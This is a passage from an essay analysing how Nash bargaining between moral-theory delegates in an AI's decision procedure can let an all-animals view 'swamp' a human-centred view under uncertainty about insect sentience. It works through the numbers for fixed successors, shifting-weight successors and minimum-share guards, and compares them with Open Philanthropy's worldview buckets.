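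| Arrangement | Animals' share, insects sentient | Animals' share, insects not sentient | Human-centred delegate expects | All-animals delegate expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain after the answer | 20% | 20% | 0.8 | 20.2 |
| Bargain before the answer | 100% | 0% | 0.9 | 100 |

The human-centred delegate gives up 80% of the budget in a case with a probability of 0.1, an expected loss of 8% of the budget. In return, it gets another 20% in a case with a probability of 0.9, an expected gain of 18%. Both delegates gain overall, so both would vote for a successor that carried out this deal.

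If insects then prove to be sentient, people get nothing, even though the AI still has 80% credence in the theory that only people matter. If the AI receives a new budget every year, people get nothing in later years either, because the same fact determines how every budget is spent. A cap on seats stops the all-animals delegate from taking more than its share by claiming that the stakes are enormous, but the human-centred delegate can still trade away its own share and so consent to being swamped.

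Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the more familiar kind of swamping with Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because there are so many. The delegates' deal, by contrast, spends nothing on insects while their sentience looks unlikely and is unproven, as long as the successor's weights are set to favor insects only after proof.

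Nash bargaining permits such a lopsided deal because, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out, it avoids leaving any theory with a low expected gain but takes no account of how that gain is spread across circumstances. Suppose one option is worth 2 to theory A and 1 to theory B if a coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Another is always worth 2 to A and 1 to B. With equal credences and a disagreement point of zero, the rule selects the first option, which gives each theory an expected gain of 1.5. In the same way, a 90% chance of the whole budget counts as an excellent result for the human-centred theory, and the possibility of getting nothing doesn't count as a separate harm.

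### Fixed weights and partial evidence

A fixed successor can carry out the deal because the same weights lead it to opposite choices depending on whether insects are sentient. Dividing each delegate's credence by its gain gives weights of about 0.89 for the human-centred delegate and 0.002 for the all-animals delegate. If insects are sentient, spending everything on animals scores 0.002 × 1,000 = 2, which beats 0.89 for spending it on people. If they aren't, spending everything on animals scores only 0.002, so the successor chooses people.

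Any ratio between 1:1 and 1,000:1 in favour of the human-centred delegate would produce the same two choices. But the ratio matters a great deal if the evidence leaves the AI unsure whether insects are sentient. With the weights above (a ratio of about 444:1), the successor moves the entire budget to animals once it thinks insects are more than 44% likely to be sentient. With a ratio of 900:1, it waits until it is 90% sure. With a ratio of 10:1, a probability of less than 1% is enough, so it would spend everything on animals from the start.

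Delegates who expect partial evidence would therefore also want to bargain in advance over how to respond to it. Suppose the AI will only ever see one test, which insects pass with probability 0.8 if they are sentient and 0.2 if they aren't. The chance of a pass is 26%, and a pass would raise the probability of sentience to 31%. The Nash bargaining solution then gives animals nothing after a failure and 77% of the budget after a pass, even though insects would still probably not be sentient. The human-centred delegate expects 0.8 whether the bargaining happens before or after the test, while the all-animals delegate expects about 62 from bargaining before it and 20 from bargaining after it.

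### Changing the numbers

If both delegates start with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1 that insects are sentient, and will learn the answer for certain, animals get 40% of the budget when insects prove sentient. In general, animals' share in that case is the all-animals delegate's credence divided by the probability of sentience, up to the whole budget. This is because a delegate with a fifth of the seats can claim a fifth of the budget on average, and the all-animals delegate takes its entire claim when insects are sentient. In that case, its share doubles at a probability of 0.5 and reaches the whole budget at 0.2 or below.

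So the less likely the delegates think insects are to be sentient, the more animals get if insects do turn out to be sentient. At a probability of 0.5, the human-centred delegate no longer gains from the deal, because it expects 0.8, the same as it would get from bargaining afterwards. The all-animals delegate still gains, expecting 200 instead of about 100.

Kaczmarek and colleagues say that a bargaining approach dissolves the problem of fanaticism. Letting delegates trade across cases weakens the cap but doesn't remove it. If the all-animals delegate's theory had a credence of only 1%, animals would get 10% of the budget if insects proved sentient, assuming again that the delegates had initially given sentience a probability of 10%. Animals would get the whole budget only if that initial probability had been 1% or less.

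The size of the stakes hardly affects the deal. The all-animals delegate values a full budget at 1 if insects aren't sentient. At a probability of 0.1, the deal would be the same whether the delegate valued that budget at 10 or at a million if insects are sentient. It would start to change only if the value with sentient insects dropped below 2.25. Better counts of the world's insects would therefore do little to prevent swamping by consent.

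Approaches that use a common scale depend much more on the choice of units. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy found this when it compared a "human-centric" worldview with an "animal-inclusive" one. If the unit is an improved human life, an improved chicken life is worth nothing on the human-centric view and at least 0.01 on the animal-inclusive view, so even a modest credence in the animal-inclusive view sends a lot of money to chickens. If the unit is an improved chicken life, an improved human life is worth fewer than 100 units on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view, so even a modest credence in the human-centric view favours spending on humans. The delegates' bargain avoids the choice of units, but the human-centred delegate can still end up with nothing.

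The human-centred delegate does better if it bargains from a stronger position. The figures so far assume that both delegates get nothing without a deal. If the parliament would instead continue without a deal, giving the human-centred delegate 0.8 and the all-animals delegate 20.2, the Nash bargaining solution gives animals 56% of the budget when insects are sentient and nothing otherwise. The human-centred delegate then expects 0.94 and the all-animals delegate expects 56. If the probability that insects are sentient is 0.5, the animals' share falls to 24%. In both cases the successor's weights come out at exactly 1,000 to 1. With those weights, every split scores the same if insects are sentient, so the delegates would have to write the agreed split into the successor's instructions.

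This protection comes from counting credences twice, in the share each delegate holds without a deal and again in the exponents. Without the exponents, as in Kaczmarek and colleagues' marketplace, animals get the whole budget if insects are sentient, even though the human-centred delegate starts with a share of 0.8.

A delegate can also value its first dollars more than its last. Suppose the human-centred delegate's utility is the square root of the share spent on people, the probability that insects are sentient is 0.1, and neither delegate gets anything if they fail to agree. If insects are sentient, animals get about 96% of the budget. People get the other 4%, which gives their delegate about a fifth of the utility of a full budget. Overall, the human-centred delegate's expected utility is 0.92, and the all-animals delegate's is about 96.

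The human-centred delegate now strongly dislikes ending up with very little, which weakens its bargaining position because it will settle for less to avoid that outcome. Lloyd illustrates this with a donor who has 60% credence in a theory favouring global health and 40% in one favouring future generations. The health delegate's utility is the square root of its share of the money, the other delegate's is proportional to its share, and a random dictator decides if they disagree. The health delegate accepts only about half the money, less than its share of the credence, to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

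### Delegates who disagree about insects

Now suppose the human-centred delegate puts the probability that insects are sentient at 0.02 and the all-animals delegate puts it at 0.4. The deal again gives animals everything if insects are sentient and nothing otherwise. Each delegate likes the deal even more than before because, by their own forecasts, the human-centred delegate expects 0.98 instead of 0.8 and the all-animals delegate expects 400 instead of about 80.

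The all-animals delegate's forecast has almost no effect on the terms, because it multiplies the value of every share in the sentient case by the same factor, just as higher stakes do. Animals get a share equal to the all-animals delegate's credence divided by the human-centred delegate's probability of sentience, again up to the whole budget. If the human-centred delegate's forecast were 0.5 and the all-animals delegate's were 0.1, animals would get 40%, the same as when both forecasts were 0.5.

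A sceptical human-centred delegate therefore gives up its share for little in return, so the all-animals delegate has a reason to withhold its evidence until after the vote. If it raised the other delegate's probability of insect sentience from 0.02 to 0.5 before they bargained, animals would get 40% instead of 100% when insects proved sentient. An AI could remove this incentive by giving both delegates its own forecast.

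The deal would pass the no-betting test, because both delegates would prefer it to bargaining afterwards if they agreed on a probability of 0.1. It would fail the stricter test, which requires both delegates to gain under each delegate's forecast. If the all-animals delegate's 0.4 were right, the human-centred delegate could expect 0.6 from the deal, less than the 0.8 it would get by waiting.

This deal doesn't require shifting weights either. A finding that insects are sentient would raise the all-animals delegate's relative weight twentyfold, but a fixed successor whose ratio was below 1,000 to 1 would give that delegate the whole budget even without the increase. The bet on sentience and the difference in stakes both favor that delegate.

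### The four designs

The table compares the designs when both delegates start at 0.1, learn the answer for certain and get nothing if they fail to reach a deal. The standing parliament in the first row bargains over each case separately and can't enforce promises from one case to the next.

| Design | Animals' share, insects sentient | Animals' share, insects not sentient | Human-centred delegate expects | All-animals delegate expects |
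|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing parliament | 20% | 20% | 0.8 | 20.2 |
| Fixed successor | 100% | 0% | 0.9 | 100 |
| Shifting-weight successor | 100% | 0% | 0.9 | 100 |
| Deals redrawn under present evidence | 20% | 20% | 0.8 | 20.2 |

A standing parliament that could enforce deals between its delegates would do the same for insects as the fixed successor. Without enforcement, the human-centred delegate would break the deal as soon as it learned that insects were sentient, so the all-animals delegate would never agree to it.

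Redrawing the deals under present evidence gives the same split, because a human-centred delegate that had always known insects were sentient would never have traded away its 80%. The rule protects people from swamping, but it leaves the human-centred delegate 0.1 worse off in expectation than a successor would, and the all-animals delegate about 80 worse off.

The two successors behave identically here because the delegates share a forecast, and in that special case Critch and Russell's weights stay fixed. They behave differently if the delegates make different forecasts on other subjects. Suppose the shifting-weight successor starts at 444 to 1 in favour of the human-centred delegate, and the all-animals delegate's relative weight grows tenfold because it has predicted the weather well. The successor would then move the whole budget to animals once it judged insects about 4% likely to be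 sentient, instead of 44%. If the human-centred delegate's weight tripled instead, the ratio would pass 1,000 to 1 and the successor would spend nothing on animals even if it were certain that insects could suffer.

Open Philanthropy has faced a similar choice in allocating its money. In an essay on worldview diversification, it explained that following its single best guess would have meant focusing exclusively on one cause, possibly animal welfare. It chose to put significant resources behind every worldview it found highly plausible. In a later update, it described dividing its capital into "buckets", each following one worldview. This resembles a standing parliament with seats for the human-centred and animal-inclusive views.

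The same update considers an example with the credences used here, 80% for one worldview and 20% for the other. If the second worldview is right, its giving opportunities are 1,000 times as good. Open Philanthropy saw this as an argument for giving the second worldview more than 20% of the money, though it expected to stop well short of giving it everything.

It also considered enforcing deals that worldviews might have made before anyone knew which causes were most promising. For example, worldviews focused on the long-term future might get more money if the risk of civilization collapsing turned out to be high, and less if it turned out to be low. Enforcing these deals would make a standing parliament behave more like the successor. If an AI enforced every deal in full, including the one the delegates would have made about insects when their sentience looked unlikely, it would bring back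 the swamping that separate buckets are supposed to prevent.

### Guards and their cost

The simplest guard is a minimum share for people, which the designers would have to add as a separate rule because the successor's weights can't provide one in this model. When insects are sentient, the successor gives everything to animals if the ratio of its weights is below 1,000 to 1, and everything to people if the ratio is above that.

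| Guarantee | Animals' share, insects sentient | Animals' share, insects not sentient | Human-centred delegate expects | All-animals delegate expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 100 |
| 10% for people | 90% | 0% | 0.91 | 90 |
| 50% for people | 50% | 0% | 0.95 | 50 |
| 10% for people and 10% for animals | 90% | 10% | 0.82 | 90.1 |
| 80% for people and 20% for animals | 20% | 20% | 0.80 | 20.2 |

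Each extra ten percentage points guaranteed to people lowers the expected value for the all-animals delegate by 10 and raises it for the human-centred delegate by 0.01. The two delegates' units aren't comparable, so these figures don't show whether the guard is worth having. But they do show that the all-animals delegate would prefer the successor to a standing parliament until people were guaranteed almost 80%.

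Guaranteeing both sides a share wastes some of the gains from trade, though it looks fairer. If insects aren't sentient, the animals' 10% adds only 0.09 to what the all-animals delegate expects and takes the same amount from the human-centred delegate. Both would prefer a deal that gave animals 95% if insects were sentient and nothing if they weren't. The human-centred delegate would then expect 0.905 and the all-animals delegate 95. If each side were guaranteed 20%, the human-centred delegate would expect only 0.74 and would rather keep the parliament.

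Open Philanthropy planned a guarantee of this kind for what it called "straightforward charity", meaning work that clearly helps people without relying on speculative claims. It proposed to set aside about 10% of its capital for this work, and to add more if its other decisions left the work with less than that. It did so partly because it worried about deceiving itself. An AI's designers might share that worry if they weren't sure they had measured the delegates' utilities correctly.

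Steeply diminishing returns do little to protect people. When the human-centred delegate's utility was the square root of its share, people kept 4%. With the tenth root, which makes even a tiny share worth a lot, they keep about 3%, because the delegate is satisfied with less. No root would leave people with more than about 5%. If both delegates' utilities follow the square root, people keep about 14%, and the delegates expect about 0.94 and 93.

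The designers might instead limit how much the all-animals delegate can value the discovery. Lowering the 1,000 to 10 would not be enough, since the deal stays the same for any value above 2.25. To change the deal, they would have to make the delegate almost indifferent to whether insects are sentient. If they made it completely indifferent, the delegates could no longer gain by trading between the two cases, and the all-animals delegate would no longer represent its theory.

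The AI could make the transition less drastic by spreading it over several years, as Open Philanthropy described doing with large budget changes, especially cuts. If animals' share rose by 20 percentage points a year, starting in the first year after the discovery, it would average 60% over the first five years. The all-animals delegate would lose 40% of what it expected from those years. The human-centred delegate's expected value would rise from 0.90 to 0.94, but people would still get nothing after the five years.

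Diminishing returns on work for insects may partly protect spending on people. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Fund* cites diminishing returns as one reason not to concentrate all resources on one cause, and Open Philanthropy noted that few people and organisations were looking for highly cost-effective ways to help animals. Suppose work on insects could achieve its full value with 30% of the AI's budget. The delegates would then leave 70% for people even if insects were sentient. The all-animals delegate would still expect 100, and the human-centred delegate would expect 0.97. But if the designers imposed a 30% limit when more money for insects would do just as much good per dollar, the all-animals delegate would expect only 30.
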